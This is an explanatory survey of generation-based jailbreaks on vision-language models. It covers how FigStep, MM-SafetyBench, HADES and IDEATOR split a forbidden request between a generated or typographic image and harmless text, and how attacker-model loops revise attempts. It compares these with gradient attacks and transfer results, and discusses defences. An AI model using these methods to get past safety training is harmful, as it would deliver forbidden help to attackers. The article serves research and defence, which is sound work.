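# Generation-based jailbreak attacks on vision-language models

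## Vision-language models and the attacks made with generators

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read charts, describe photographs and ask questions about scanned documents. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud or weapons, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. Since 2023, researchers have built jailbreaks that rely partly on images. In some, the attacker uses a model's internals to compute tiny changes to an image's pixels. In others, the attacker makes the image with an image generator or by rendering text as a picture, and may use a language model to write the accompanying text. Attacks of the second kind, called generation-based attacks, don't require access to the model's internals, so anyone who can chat with the model can try one.

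### From an image to an answer

When a user gives a vision-language model a photograph of a bus timetable and asks "When does the last bus leave?", the photograph first passes through a vision encoder. This neural network turns the pixels into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent what the picture shows. Many models use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions. A projection layer then maps the vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model processes the picture and word vectors together and writes its answer piece by piece. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes this process as three functions, one that encodes each input, one that fuses the results into a joint representation, and one that produces the output.

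Vision-language models differ mostly in how they connect the image encoder to the language model. Some use cross-attention instead of a projection. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also describes a variant in which a separate expert model first converts the image into text. In all of these designs, writing in the image reaches the same language model as the typed question, so a filter that reads only the typed question checks just one of the two inputs.

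Developers train a vision-language model for safety late in its development. A language model first learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, which does not teach it to be harmless. In instruction tuning, developers then train it on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge answers, a second model learns their preferences, and developers use that model to adjust the first. The trained model tends to refuse requests like those in its training examples. This is a learned tendency, not a list of forbidden subjects, and it can fail when a request takes an unfamiliar form.

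Safety training is usually strongest for text, as Jain and colleagues observe, so an attacker can try to convey the same intent through an image or another kind of input. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, give two more reasons why images are a weak point. First, text consists of separate symbols, whereas pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can make small adjustments to an image far more freely. Second, when developers teach a language model to handle images, they commonly freeze the vision encoder and retrain the projection and the language model on visual tasks. If the training data doesn't address safety, the model loses part of what it had learned about refusing. According to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, Pantazopoulos and colleagues found this kind of loss when they compared three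 vision-language models with the language models inside them.

The forgetting matters more than the pixel space for generation-based attacks because these attacks don't make fine adjustments to pixels. The explanation fits models assembled from ready-made parts better than models in which a single network handles text and images from the start, such as Chameleon and Emu3, which Liu and colleagues describe.

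In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) encoded harmful instructions in pictures and, for comparison, in plain text using an equivalent scheme. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of the requests in the picture version and 10.7% in the text version, which gives an idea of how much image input can help an attacker. Both versions allowed five tries per request, which raises both figures but does not explain the gap.

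In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) sent 313 forbidden requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The requests succeeded in 1.3% of cases without a picture, in none with a harmless, unrelated picture, and in 28.4% with an attack picture. So adding an image does not by itself make the requests more likely to succeed. The study's automated judge belongs to the same model family as GPT-4o, and its success rates differed from those of an outside judge by up to 18 percentage points. An error that large would reduce the effect of the attack pictures but not eliminate it.

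### The basic terms

Suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal how a film ends, and the model refuses when users ask directly. A user who gets the ending by uploading a picture with a roundabout question has jailbroken the model. If the model only describes the picture, it has misunderstood the question and has not been jailbroken. Chen, Li and colleagues trace the term "jailbreak" to 2007, when George Hotz unlocked the first iPhone from its carrier.

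An attacker with **black-box access** can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues use a strict definition, in which the attacker may build any image and any text but has no access to the weights, gradients or probabilities for the words of the answer. **White-box access** means having the weights as well, for example because the developer published them. The attacker can then calculate, for every pixel of a film poster, which small change would make the model more likely to give the true ending. Several surveys add a gray-box case, where the attacker knows only part of the model, such as the vision encoder.

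**Transfer** is an attack's success on a model other than the one it was made against. A poster computed on one model may also make a second, closed model reveal the ending, which is how white-box methods can work against commercial systems. In a real and fairly harmless case described in the survey by Ye and colleagues, Dong and colleagues computed images on vision encoders to which they had full access, and Google's Bard chatbot then described those images wrongly in 22% of cases.

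The **attack success rate** is the share of requests for which the attack obtains the forbidden answer. The rate means little without knowing who judged the answers and how many attempts each request had. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues used an automated judge that scored refusals 0 and other answers from 0 to 1, averaging ratings of how specific and how convincing they were. They counted a score of 0.5 or more on a single attempt as success. Azulay and colleagues had three models vote on a four-step scale and counted a request as successful if any of five attempts reached the top step. Their 40.9% should therefore not be ranked against the 28.4% for GPT-4o, and the models and attacks also differed.

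### Who the attacker is

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who chooses both the picture and the text, reads the reply and can try again. Prompt injection through images differs in that an honest user uploads a picture in which a third party has planted an instruction. For example, a user photographs a café menu and asks what is good there, and the model recommends the soup because of an instruction to AI systems in the menu's small print.

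Jain and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaks in their survey. Of the 65 works they tabulate, 21 target safety and alignment and 14 target control of the model's behaviour. Defenders should make the same distinction. In an injection attack, the user's typed question is innocent and the user would want a warning. In a jailbreak, the user wrote or chose the text, so the text is also evidence of the attack, and warning the user achieves nothing. Some checks work against both, especially those that read text inside images. The generation-based jailbreaks covered here come from the user.

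An attacker no longer has to find or draw a picture, because text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E can make one from a sentence. Liu and colleagues explain the usual method, diffusion, in which a model learns to estimate and remove noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, while a text encoder turns the user's sentence into a condition that guides the process. The sentence "A lighthouse in fog" produces a different picture for each random start. Some newer systems use other methods. Emu3, for example, predicts pieces of an image one after another, the way a language model predicts words. A language model can also write the sentence for the generator, so software can produce both the sentence and the picture, in whatever quantity the attacker is willing to pay for.

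### Two kinds of attack, and the cases in between

The division of these attacks into generation-based and optimization-based goes back at least to Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*. In their account, generation-based attacks use image generators such as Stable Diffusion to embed malicious content in a picture. Optimization-based attacks use gradients to alter an image, often almost invisibly. The attacker usually does this on a stand-in model with white-box access, then presents the altered image to the real target. *Odysseus* (2025), a paper on attacks against commercial systems, similarly divides attacks into "optimization-based" and "domain transfer".

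Surveys published in 2026 classify attacks in other ways. Jain and colleagues sort them by what the attacker wants to break: the correctness of answers, safety, control over the model's behaviour, or the training process. They classify access to the model separately. Chen, Li and colleagues divide visual jailbreaks into three categories. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes attacks by the attacker's access, the timing of the attack, how the prompt is manipulated and any extension to a wider system. Most of these schemes put the two kinds of image in different categories.

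| Scheme | Sorts by | Picture from an image generator | Image altered along gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Imteaj | how the image came about | generation-based | optimization-based |
| Liu and colleagues | access, and the level attacked | black-box, "transfer injection" | gray-box or white-box, gradient-based |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | inputs changed, and the route | prompt-based image injection | combined prompt and image perturbation, or proxy-model transfer |
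| Jain and colleagues | the attacker's aim | safety and jailbreak attacks | the same, if the aim is a forbidden answer |

Sorting attacks by aim helps an organisation decide which incidents to worry about. It is less useful for choosing a detector, because it groups generated photographs with images full of computed noise. The three categories of Chen, Li and colleagues are also uneven. The first includes attacks on text-to-image systems and one attack that poisons training data, while the third is defined by the route to the target, regardless of what the image looks like. The older division is still more practical for a defender who must decide what to check in an uploaded file.

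The category of generation-based attacks does not have sharp boundaries. Hossain and Imteaj include FigStep, which renders a request as writing and needs only a font, not a generative model. They also include HADES, which adds gradient-computed noise to a generated picture and writing, though both Ye and colleagues and Liu and colleagues list it as a white-box attack. Zer0-Jack, which Liu and colleagues also cover, is hard to classify because it follows gradients without having the model's weights. It makes small changes to an image, measures how the output probabilities shift, and estimates the gradient from those shifts. It therefore still needs the probabilities, which a strict black-box attacker does not have.

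The word "optimization" is also ambiguous. An attacker model can repeatedly rewrite its prompt for the image generator in response to the target's replies, which is optimization in the ordinary sense but uses no gradients. Newer attacks are even harder to categorize. *StructBreak* (2026) divides existing work into typographic attacks and adversarial perturbations, then presents an attack that it assigns to neither. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) acknowledges that no categorization of attacks or defences is unique.

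The most workable way to distinguish generation-based from gradient-based attacks is by whether the attacker used gradients. An attack is generation-based if its image, its text or both come from generative models or from rendered text, and the attacker computed no gradients on the image. It is gradient-based if the attacker adjusted pixels or tokens step by step along a model's gradients, including estimated ones. A mixed attack has parts of both kinds, and a defender should address each part separately. Sim-CLIP+, a vision encoder that Hossain and Imteaj hardened mainly against pixel noise, addresses the gradient-based part, but readable text next to the noise needs a different check.

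A defender first needs to recognise generated attacks, which takes some knowledge of how people produce the images and texts. The next step is to test the defender's own model, because success rates measured on other models are a poor guide. In the study by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, one attack succeeded on 81% of requests to GPT-4o and on 2% of the same requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Detection is worth building only after these two steps. It can involve searching for the hidden watermark that some generators leave in their pictures, or using optical character recognition (OCR) to extract text from an image. Both kinds of check miss some attacks, so the last step is to combine them with others, including checks on the model's answers. Azulay and colleagues found that standard text classifiers could flag harmful answers even when the picture had got past the input filters.

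## How attackers generate the images and the texts

Most generation-based attacks split a request between an image and a typed text. The image carries the part that the target model would refuse if it were typed, and the text asks the model to do something with the image. Early attacks follow a fixed procedure that turns each request into one image and one text. Later ones automate more of the work by adding a language model that examines the result of an attempt and tries again.

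### Attacks that follow a fixed procedure

The simplest procedure needs no image generator. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) rewords a forbidden question as the heading of an unfinished list and puts it in a blank image as writing. The typed text, which is the same for every request, asks the model to fill in what the image leaves out, without mentioning the subject. In the earlier example of a model that must not reveal how a film ends, the image would contain a heading about the last scene and the typed text would ask for the details.

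In FigStep, the picture contains the harmful request, and the typed text is an instruction to act on it. Refusal training on typed requests and filters that read only the typed text both fail because that text is harmless. Gong and colleagues point out that the picture and the text support each other, whereas in prompt injection the writing in the picture conflicts with the user's instruction. A check for conflict between the two inputs would therefore miss FigStep.

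The study used 500 questions on ten forbidden topics and six open models, and people read all the answers. When asked plainly, the models gave forbidden answers to 44.8% of the questions on average. With FigStep, that rose to 82.5%, counting a question as a success if any of five attempts worked. On a subset of 50 questions, even a single attempt worked for 82% of the questions on LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, and for about 60% on two others.

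The models in this average had very different starting points. One version of the open model MiniGPT-4, built on the language model Vicuna-13B, already answered 83.4% of the plain questions, and FigStep raised that only to 85.2%. The version built on Llama 2, which Meta had trained more strictly, went from 23.8% to 82.6%. A third model, CogVLM, went from 8.2% to 87%, but its low starting figure is weak evidence of safety because it handled questions without a picture badly, and many of its "safe" answers were meaningless rather than refusals.

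A picture can also show the subject instead of naming it. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to pick out the phrase that makes a question dangerous and Stable Diffusion to draw it. They then reworded the question to refer to the picture. In the film example, the picture would show the film's poster and the user would ask how "this film" ends. They also made an image of the phrase as text, for comparison, and an image that combined the drawing and the text.

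The rewording defeats any safeguard that reacts to particular words, since the typed question no longer contains them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues suspect that a picture related to the question also helps the attack, because it engages the part of the model that connects vision and language, which developers usually train on data without safety examples. When the picture is unrelated, they think the language model dominates and refuses.

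In the original evaluation, the drawing raised the attack's success rate only modestly. Across 1,680 questions from 13 scenarios, the success rate on the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 was 41.0% with text only, 45.4% with the drawing, 71.5% with the writing and 72.1% with both. On the larger version, the drawing added less than one percentage point.

These averages include five scenarios on politics, law, finance, health and government decisions, where an answer could count as unsafe because it expressed a political opinion or lacked a disclaimer. The smaller model gave unsafe answers to 79% to 95% of those questions without a picture. In the other eight scenarios, which involve plainly harmful requests, the unweighted average rate of unsafe answers was 11% with text only, 16% with the drawing and 55% with the writing.

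In two scenarios, malware and pornography, the drawing lowered the success rate. One likely reason is that the model can't always work out from a drawing what the user wants. Malware has no particular appearance, and once the word is removed from the question, a model that can't identify the picture can't give the forbidden answer. Writing the word in the image avoids this problem, provided the model can read it.

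### Attacks that revise their own output

*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo et al., 2024) introduces HADES, an attack that combines several elements in one image. It moves the dangerous word from the typed request into writing in the image, much as MM-SafetyBench does. An image generator then makes a picture of the subject, which the attack revises over a few rounds. In each round, one model captions the picture, a judge model scores how harmful the caption is and explains the score, and an attacker model uses both to write a new prompt for the generator. The attack then places the final picture above the writing.

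Attackers with white-box access can add a third strip of noise computed from gradients, which makes the target more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. This strip makes full HADES a mixed attack, but the study reports results for each stage, so readers can assess the generated parts without the noise. The figures below are average success rates, in per cent, over 750 harmful instructions. GPT-4V was OpenAI's first vision model in the GPT-4 series, and Gemini Pro Vision was an early Google model.

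| Target model | Writing, with the original request | Dangerous word removed from the text | Generated picture added | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 65.6 | 58.1 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| LLaVA, built on Llama 2 | 31.1 | 37.6 | 64.9 | 82.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 34.4 | 51.3 | 71.6 | no access |
| GPT-4V | 1.7 | 3.2 | 15.1 | no access |

Removing the dangerous word made the attack more effective on Gemini Pro Vision but less effective on LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues say this was because LLaVA-1.5 often misread the writing in the image and treated the request as harmless. They add that the model had weak defences against typed requests, so hiding the word helped the attacker little. Li and colleagues expected the attack to become more effective as models got better at reading images. The test also put the open models at a disadvantage, because the testers prompted them up to five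 times to get them to read the word correctly.

The generated picture added between 12 and 27 percentage points to the attack success rate, far more than in MM-SafetyBench, where adding a drawing to the writing made almost no difference. The revision loop may account for some of this gap. HADES revises its pictures to look more harmful, and success rose on every tested model as the number of revisions grew. But the two studies also used different requests and different judges, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the loop.

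The HADES loop evaluates the image using its caption, without querying the target model. *IDEATOR* (2024) describes an attack that adapts to the target's replies. Its attacker model is also a vision-language model, and it writes both the typed text and the prompt used to generate the image.

The attack runs in a loop. The attacker model receives the goal in words and writes a text and a description of an image. A diffusion model generates the image from the description. The target receives the image and the text, and replies. The attacker model then receives the reply and the image, and writes a short analysis of what went wrong, followed by a new text and a new description. The attacker model keeps the history of the exchange, but the target receives each attempt as a new conversation.

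The attack repeats this cycle in both depth and breadth. Depth is the number of attempts in one chain, each a revision of the one before. Breadth is the number of chains that start separately from the same goal. In the film example, one chain might begin with a quiz and another with a request for a review, and the attack would then revise each separately. The largest setting in the study is seven chains of three attempts, which allows up to 21 attempts per goal.

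IDEATOR does not give the image and the text fixed functions. Some images contain writing, some conceal the harmful subject, and some illustrate a role-play that the text sets up. The images tended to look less harmful over successive rounds, whereas in HADES they look more harmful. A filter that rejects visibly harmful images should therefore work better against HADES than against IDEATOR.

Unlike the fixed procedures, IDEATOR gets around refusals by using each one to revise its next attempt. A target that treats every conversation separately has no record that it just refused the same thing. The provider is better placed to detect the attack, because the attempts pass through its service one after another and its logs may contain a run of related requests from one account. The revision loop in HADES leaves no such trace, because it runs entirely on the attacker's side.

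Other systems train one of the generating models instead of only prompting it. Arondight trains a language model to write harmful questions that go with harmful images. RedDiffuser tunes the image generator so that its images are more likely to elicit harmful answers from the target model.

### How well the loop worked on MiniGPT-4

The main test of *IDEATOR* used 100 goals from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, and people judged the answers. MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-13B) was both the attacker and the target. The target complied with 35% of the goals with no attack, 66% under the MM-SafetyBench procedure, and 94% under IDEATOR, which used an average of 5.34 queries.

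That average covers only the successful attacks. If each of the six failures used all 21 attempts, the mean over all 100 goals is about 6.3 attempts, which is still few for an attacker. A provider that limits refused requests per account would have to set the limit very low to interfere with most of these attacks.

The figure of 94% also depends heavily on the number of attempts. The study varied breadth and depth separately, with these success rates in per cent:

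| Attempts per chain | 1 chain | 3 chains | 5 chains | 7 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 64 | 78 | 85 |
| 2 | 55 | 76 | 87 | 92 |
| 3 | 68 | 80 | 90 | 94 |

A single IDEATOR attempt succeeded on 45% of the goals, compared with 35% for plain requests with no attack and 66% for MM-SafetyBench. Seven parallel first attempts, without any revision, reached 85%. So a large part of IDEATOR's advantage comes from repeated attempts, and the plain requests would presumably also have done better with 21 tries each.

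The table gives little evidence that the attacker model learns much from the replies. Three attempts in one chain succeeded on 68% of the goals, compared with 64% for three separate first attempts. Seven separate first attempts did better (85%) than nine attempts arranged as three chains of three (80%). With only 100 goals, differences of four or five points could easily be chance. Still, long chains did not clearly beat fresh starts, as they should have if revision were the method's main strength.

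A second test used 40 instructions in four categories. IDEATOR raised the success rate from 30.8% to 100% for attacks on people's identity, from 57.3% to 93.3% for violence and crime, from 53.3% to 88.9% for disinformation, and from 33.3% to 66.7% for existential risks. The set is too small to support strong conclusions about any one category.

MiniGPT-4 was a weak target even when it came out in 2023. It complied with a third of the AdvBench goals when asked directly, and the same version answered most of the plain questions in the FigStep study. A 94% success rate on such a model shows that the loop produces usable attacks, but does not predict how well they would work on a current commercial model. The same project produced VLJailbreakBench, a benchmark of image-text pairs made with this method, which gives results for newer targets.

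### Whether the picture or the wording does the work

*IDEATOR* also tested the images and the texts separately. The images alone succeeded 85% of the time and the texts alone 86%. Together they reached 94% and needed fewer queries. The texts did worse on requests about crime, probably because the language model inside MiniGPT-4 had been trained to refuse those. The images did worse on hate speech and self-harm. Since the texts alone reached 86%, it is unclear how much the images contribute to these attacks.

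The usual explanation is that these attacks work mainly because of the pictures, since developers train models to refuse using text and that training doesn't carry over to inputs with pictures. According to *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), an input with a picture produces vectors that lie away from those of the text-only inputs on which the language model learned to refuse. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) compared models and found that those with a larger distance between image and text vectors answered less safely. The distance appears when the model first learns to handle images, and later fine-tuning does not remove it.

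Gong and colleagues looked for the same effect in FigStep by plotting vectors from the last layer of three models for harmless and forbidden questions. In LLaVA-1.5 and the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4, the typed questions formed two separate groups, but the FigStep versions overlapped. This fits the explanation, though some of the overlap may occur because every FigStep input contains the same typed text, which makes harmless and forbidden inputs more alike to begin with. In CogVLM, even the typed questions did not separate.

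Experiments that change the vectors are more convincing than plots. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that adding a picture shifts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with safe inputs, so the model overestimates how safe a harmful request is. When they removed that part of the shift, the models did much better on safety benchmarks and remained as useful as before. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* reports a similar recovery from a similar correction. Both corrections leave the user's wording unchanged, so they should not have helped if the wording alone caused the unsafe answers.

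The rival explanation is that these attacks are largely ordinary text jailbreaks with a picture attached. Besides the IDEATOR figures, FigStep provides some evidence for this. Gong and colleagues selected 150 questions that the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 had always refused in plain form. FigStep succeeded on 82% of those about illegal activity, 38% of those about hate speech and 86% of those about malware. When the attacker kept the same pictures but tried ten more phrasings of the typed text, the rates rose to 100%, 76% and 98%, though the extra phrasings also gave the attacker more attempts.

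Text-only attacks were much less successful on the same questions. Three gradient-free text-only jailbreaks succeeded on at most 6% of questions in every topic, and a fourth, which wraps the request in nested fiction, succeeded on 52%, 22% and 54%, depending on the topic. *PolyJailbreak* (2025) reports that rewritten text alone raised success by 49.67% on average but lowered it on LLaMA and Claude models.

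The best way to separate the two explanations is to hold one half of the input still. Gong and colleagues did this with 50 questions, giving the same content to the models in different forms. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| All the words of FigStep, typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
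| Plain question, as writing in a picture | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| FigStep's picture without its typed text | 4 | 34 | 0 |
| FigStep | 92 | 90 | 82 |

Neither explanation accounts for the results in this table on its own. If safety training didn't cover images, the plain question should have worked when written in a picture. It failed every time on LLaVA-1.5, although the model could evidently read such pictures, since FigStep had a 92% success rate. If the wording were enough, the typed version of FigStep should have come close to the real one, but its success rate was 60% on LLaVA-1.5 and only 30% on MiniGPT-4. Moving the words into the picture raised the success rate by 60 percentage points on MiniGPT-4, the model with the stricter safety training, but only in combination with a text that gave the model a task.

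Li and colleagues tested the effect of the picture more cleanly. Before building HADES, they sent the same 750 typed instructions to several models with no picture, with a blank one and with a photograph of the harmful subject. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 26.1%, 54.1% and 68.1% of them, respectively. Adding a blank picture more than doubled the success rate, even though it contained no message that could have fooled the model.

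In the same experiment, LLaVA-1.5 kept whatever refusal training it had after developers trained it on images. Without a picture, it was about as safe as the language model inside it, which answered 28.9% of the instructions. The refusal training stopped working when the prompt included an image. Another open model, MiniGPT-v2, did lose some safety on plain text, where the share of instructions answered rose from 0.1% to 8.7%, so forgetting how to refuse plays a part in some models.

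The blank picture did not raise the success rate on GPT-4V, which was 4.8% without it and 3.9% with it. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues likewise found that plain harmful requests had little success on most models, with or without a harmless, unrelated picture. The blank-picture weakness may therefore be mostly a problem of early open models. Against stronger models, a picture helps only if its content contributes to the attack.

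Chen, Dawoud and colleagues object that HADES cannot separate the effect of the image from that of the wording, because it also changes the typed request. The objection is fair if one compares the complete attack with a plain request, but it doesn't apply to the blank-picture experiment or to the step where HADES adds the generated picture and leaves the text unchanged. That step accounts for the gains of 12 to 27 points.

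They tested a narrower question, whether a picture has to fit the request. They took attack images containing generated scenes related to each request and shuffled the scenes, so that each request came with scenes made for a different one. The harmful instructions stayed exactly the same, and the images stayed equally complex. On Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, the attack's success rate fell by about 12 percentage points. The statistical evidence for a difference is strong, but the drop is about as large as the disagreement between automated judges, and the other models showed no clear effect. Relevant images seem to help an attack somewhat on at least one recent model.

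The same study weakens a third explanation, that cluttered images distract the model from its safety training. The CS-DJ attack, which spreads a request over a mosaic of contrasting pictures, is based on this idea. Earlier tests had seemed to support it, but Chen, Dawoud and colleagues found that adding tiles in their own versions of those tests also changed how visible the harmful text was. When they kept the text's visibility constant, the number of regions in the image had no detectable effect. On another model, Gemma-3-4B, a difference in padding and borders was associated with a 19-point gap, larger than the one they found for relevance. No theory had predicted this, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting small differences between attack images.

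Researchers also disagree about what goes wrong inside the model. According to Zou and colleagues, the model misjudges the request as safe. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) argues that the model recognises the harmful intent but still fails to refuse. That study used requests whose typed text was openly harmful and excluded those with the harm hidden in the picture as too ambiguous. This keeps the experiment clean, but most generation-based attacks hide the harm, so the finding applies more directly to LLaVA-1.5 and the blank picture than to FigStep.

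Azulay and colleagues measured an internal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B that normally rises before the model refuses. The signal was strongest for harmful text, weaker for openly harmful pictures, and nearly absent when the picture showed a harmless stand-in for the harmful object. It also dropped when they used a stand-in in text alone. These results suggest that pictures and disguise can each weaken the model's safeguards.

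The rival explanation therefore deserves more weight than it usually gets, particularly for results on weak models. On MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna, either the image or the text of an IDEATOR attack was nearly enough by itself, so the experiment is little help in judging what an image adds against a model that refuses well. Against the Llama 2 version, rewording did little until the attacker also moved the request into the image. In most of the successful attacks on Gemini Pro Vision and GPT-4V that Li and colleagues examined, the model carried out the instruction without first reading out the writing or describing the scene. They blame a conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful ones. Jain and colleagues also list the ability to follow instructions among the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Developers can't remove that ability without ruining the product, so training a model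 to refuse harmful images will not be enough if it still complies with harmless-sounding text that tells it to act on them.

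## How generated attacks differ from gradient-based ones

Gradient-based attacks search over pixel values, while generation-based attacks search over what a picture can show. Images made with gradients usually work only on the attacked model or closely related ones. Generated pictures transfer to other models more easily, but they often openly show or spell out what the attacker wants.

### The gradient objective

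In the film example, a gradient-based attacker looks for the slightly altered poster that makes the forbidden answer most likely. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the standard form of this objective, which in slightly different notation is:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x'}\ \log p_{\theta}(y\mid x',t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_{\infty}\le\varepsilon$$

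Here $x$ is the original poster, $x'$ is an altered version, $t$ is the typed question, $y$ is the answer the attacker wants, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The term $p_{\theta}(y\mid x',t)$ is the probability that the model answers $y$ when given the altered poster and the question. The logarithm turns a product of probabilities, one for each piece of the answer, into a sum, which makes the calculation easier without changing which image is best. The $\arg\max$ means that $x^{*}$ is the altered poster that makes this sum largest.

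The condition on the right limits how much the picture can change. The term $\lVert x'-x\rVert_{\infty}$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and $\varepsilon$ is the most the attacker allows. With a limit of 8/255, for example, no colour value moves by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change people rarely notice.

The attacker finds the image by computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the wanted answer more likely. The attacker shifts each pixel slightly in that direction, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats. This is called projected gradient descent. The wanted answer is often only an opening, and the attacker relies on the model to continue once it has agreed. In AdvBench, for example, each target answer consists of "Sure" and a restatement of the request.

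ImgJP and VisualAdv are two widely used attacks of this kind. ImgJP sums its objective over many pairs of harmful requests and agreeing answers, so that a single image also works for requests outside that set. VisualAdv uses no requests at this stage and instead raises the probability of 66 derogatory sentences. The resulting image also makes the model more likely to follow other harmful instructions. As Hossain and Imteaj present it, ImgJP lets each pixel take any value, so the image need not resemble an ordinary picture. VisualAdv has versions with and without a limit on pixel changes. Other attacks, such as UMK, adjust the text along with the pixels. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) includes UMK in its collection of test attacks.

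### Searching over meanings

In an attack like IDEATOR, the attacker changes only the prompt given to the image generator and the text sent to the target model. Replacing "a film poster" with "a torn cinema ticket" in the prompt changes nearly every pixel, but the result is still a recognizable picture. The attacker has no gradient to indicate whether the ticket will work better than the poster, so they have to try both.

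| | Gradient-based attack | Generation-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights of the target or of a stand-in model | Only the ability to send inputs and read replies |
| Cost | Mostly computing time, before the first request | A new picture, and sometimes several queries, for each request |
| Transfer | Poor in most tests, except between very similar models | Often good, but dependent on the target's safety training |
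| Reuse across requests | One image can serve many requests | Usually none |
| Appearance | Anything from invisible noise to obvious patterns | Readable writing or a recognisable scene |
| Traces for a detector | Unusual pixel patterns | Writing that OCR can extract, a visible subject, sometimes a watermark, related requests in the logs |
| Defence that fits | A hardened vision encoder, or processing that disrupts the noise | Reading the image's text, judging picture and question together, checking the answer |

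*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes generation-based attacks as resource-intensive because each picture takes human effort or extra models. This fits IDEATOR, but FigStep needs only a font. A gradient-based attacker does most of the work in advance. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) present UltraBreak in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, and their timings imply that making one image takes under three hours on a single data-centre GPU. The attacker can then attach that image to any number of requests.

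According to *Mosaic* (2026), a person glancing at the image and a filter that looks for harmful content are both more likely to miss gradient-made changes than harmful pictures or writing. However, *StructBreak* notes that ordinary processing such as compression can spoil these changes, whereas writing large enough for a model to read will usually survive it.

Mixed attacks such as HADES and RedDiffuser belong in both columns.

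### Why gradient-made images rarely transfer

Gradient-based attacks on commercial models depend on transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested transfer on over 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. They computed images against single models and against groups of eight. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful the answers were and how useful they would be to an attacker.

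Every image worked on the models it targeted, and almost none had any effect on other models. The images worked no better on models that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the attacked model. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, but did not help the image work on a ninth.

Schaeffer and colleagues found two partial exceptions. In the first, the models started from identical components and had overlapping training data. An image computed on one model raised the harmfulness score on the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. In the second, an image computed on an early version of a model still had some effect on later versions, but less with further training. By the end of training, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

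In one experiment, an image optimized against eight close relatives of a target model at once worked almost as well on the target as on those eight. The attack failed only when the target had gone through an extra training stage for its connecting layer. A company that lightly fine-tunes a public model should therefore take gradient-based attacks more seriously than one whose model has no public relatives.

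In their 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transfer is impossible, but they dispute an earlier claim of success. Niu and colleagues, who devised ImgJP, had reported that their images transferred to other open models. Niu's team counted any answer, even nonsense, as a success if it did not begin with a refusal phrase, and did not report how often the models complied without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent the prompt from one published example to the same model without an image, the answer was nearly identical.

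One possible reason for the failures is that attackers have so many images to choose from that they can easily find one that works on the attacked models and no others. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that a 512-by-512-pixel colour image can take about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ forms, compared with at most about $10^{100}$ for the short text that a well-known attack on language models adjusts.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute the failures to differences in the models' internal vectors. Two models can give identical answers while representing the same information differently, much as two maps of a town can have north in different places. A change to the input has the same effect on both models, but a change designed for one model's internal vectors works only on that model.

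Gupta and colleagues' mathematical version uses two networks with identical outputs, where the second network's internal vectors are a random rotation of the first's. An attacker finds the internal change that most affects the first network. The same change is as likely to hurt the attacker as to help when applied to the second network. The average size of its effect there is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original for vectors with $H$ dimensions, or 1.2% for 4,096 dimensions. They acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so the number is only an illustration.

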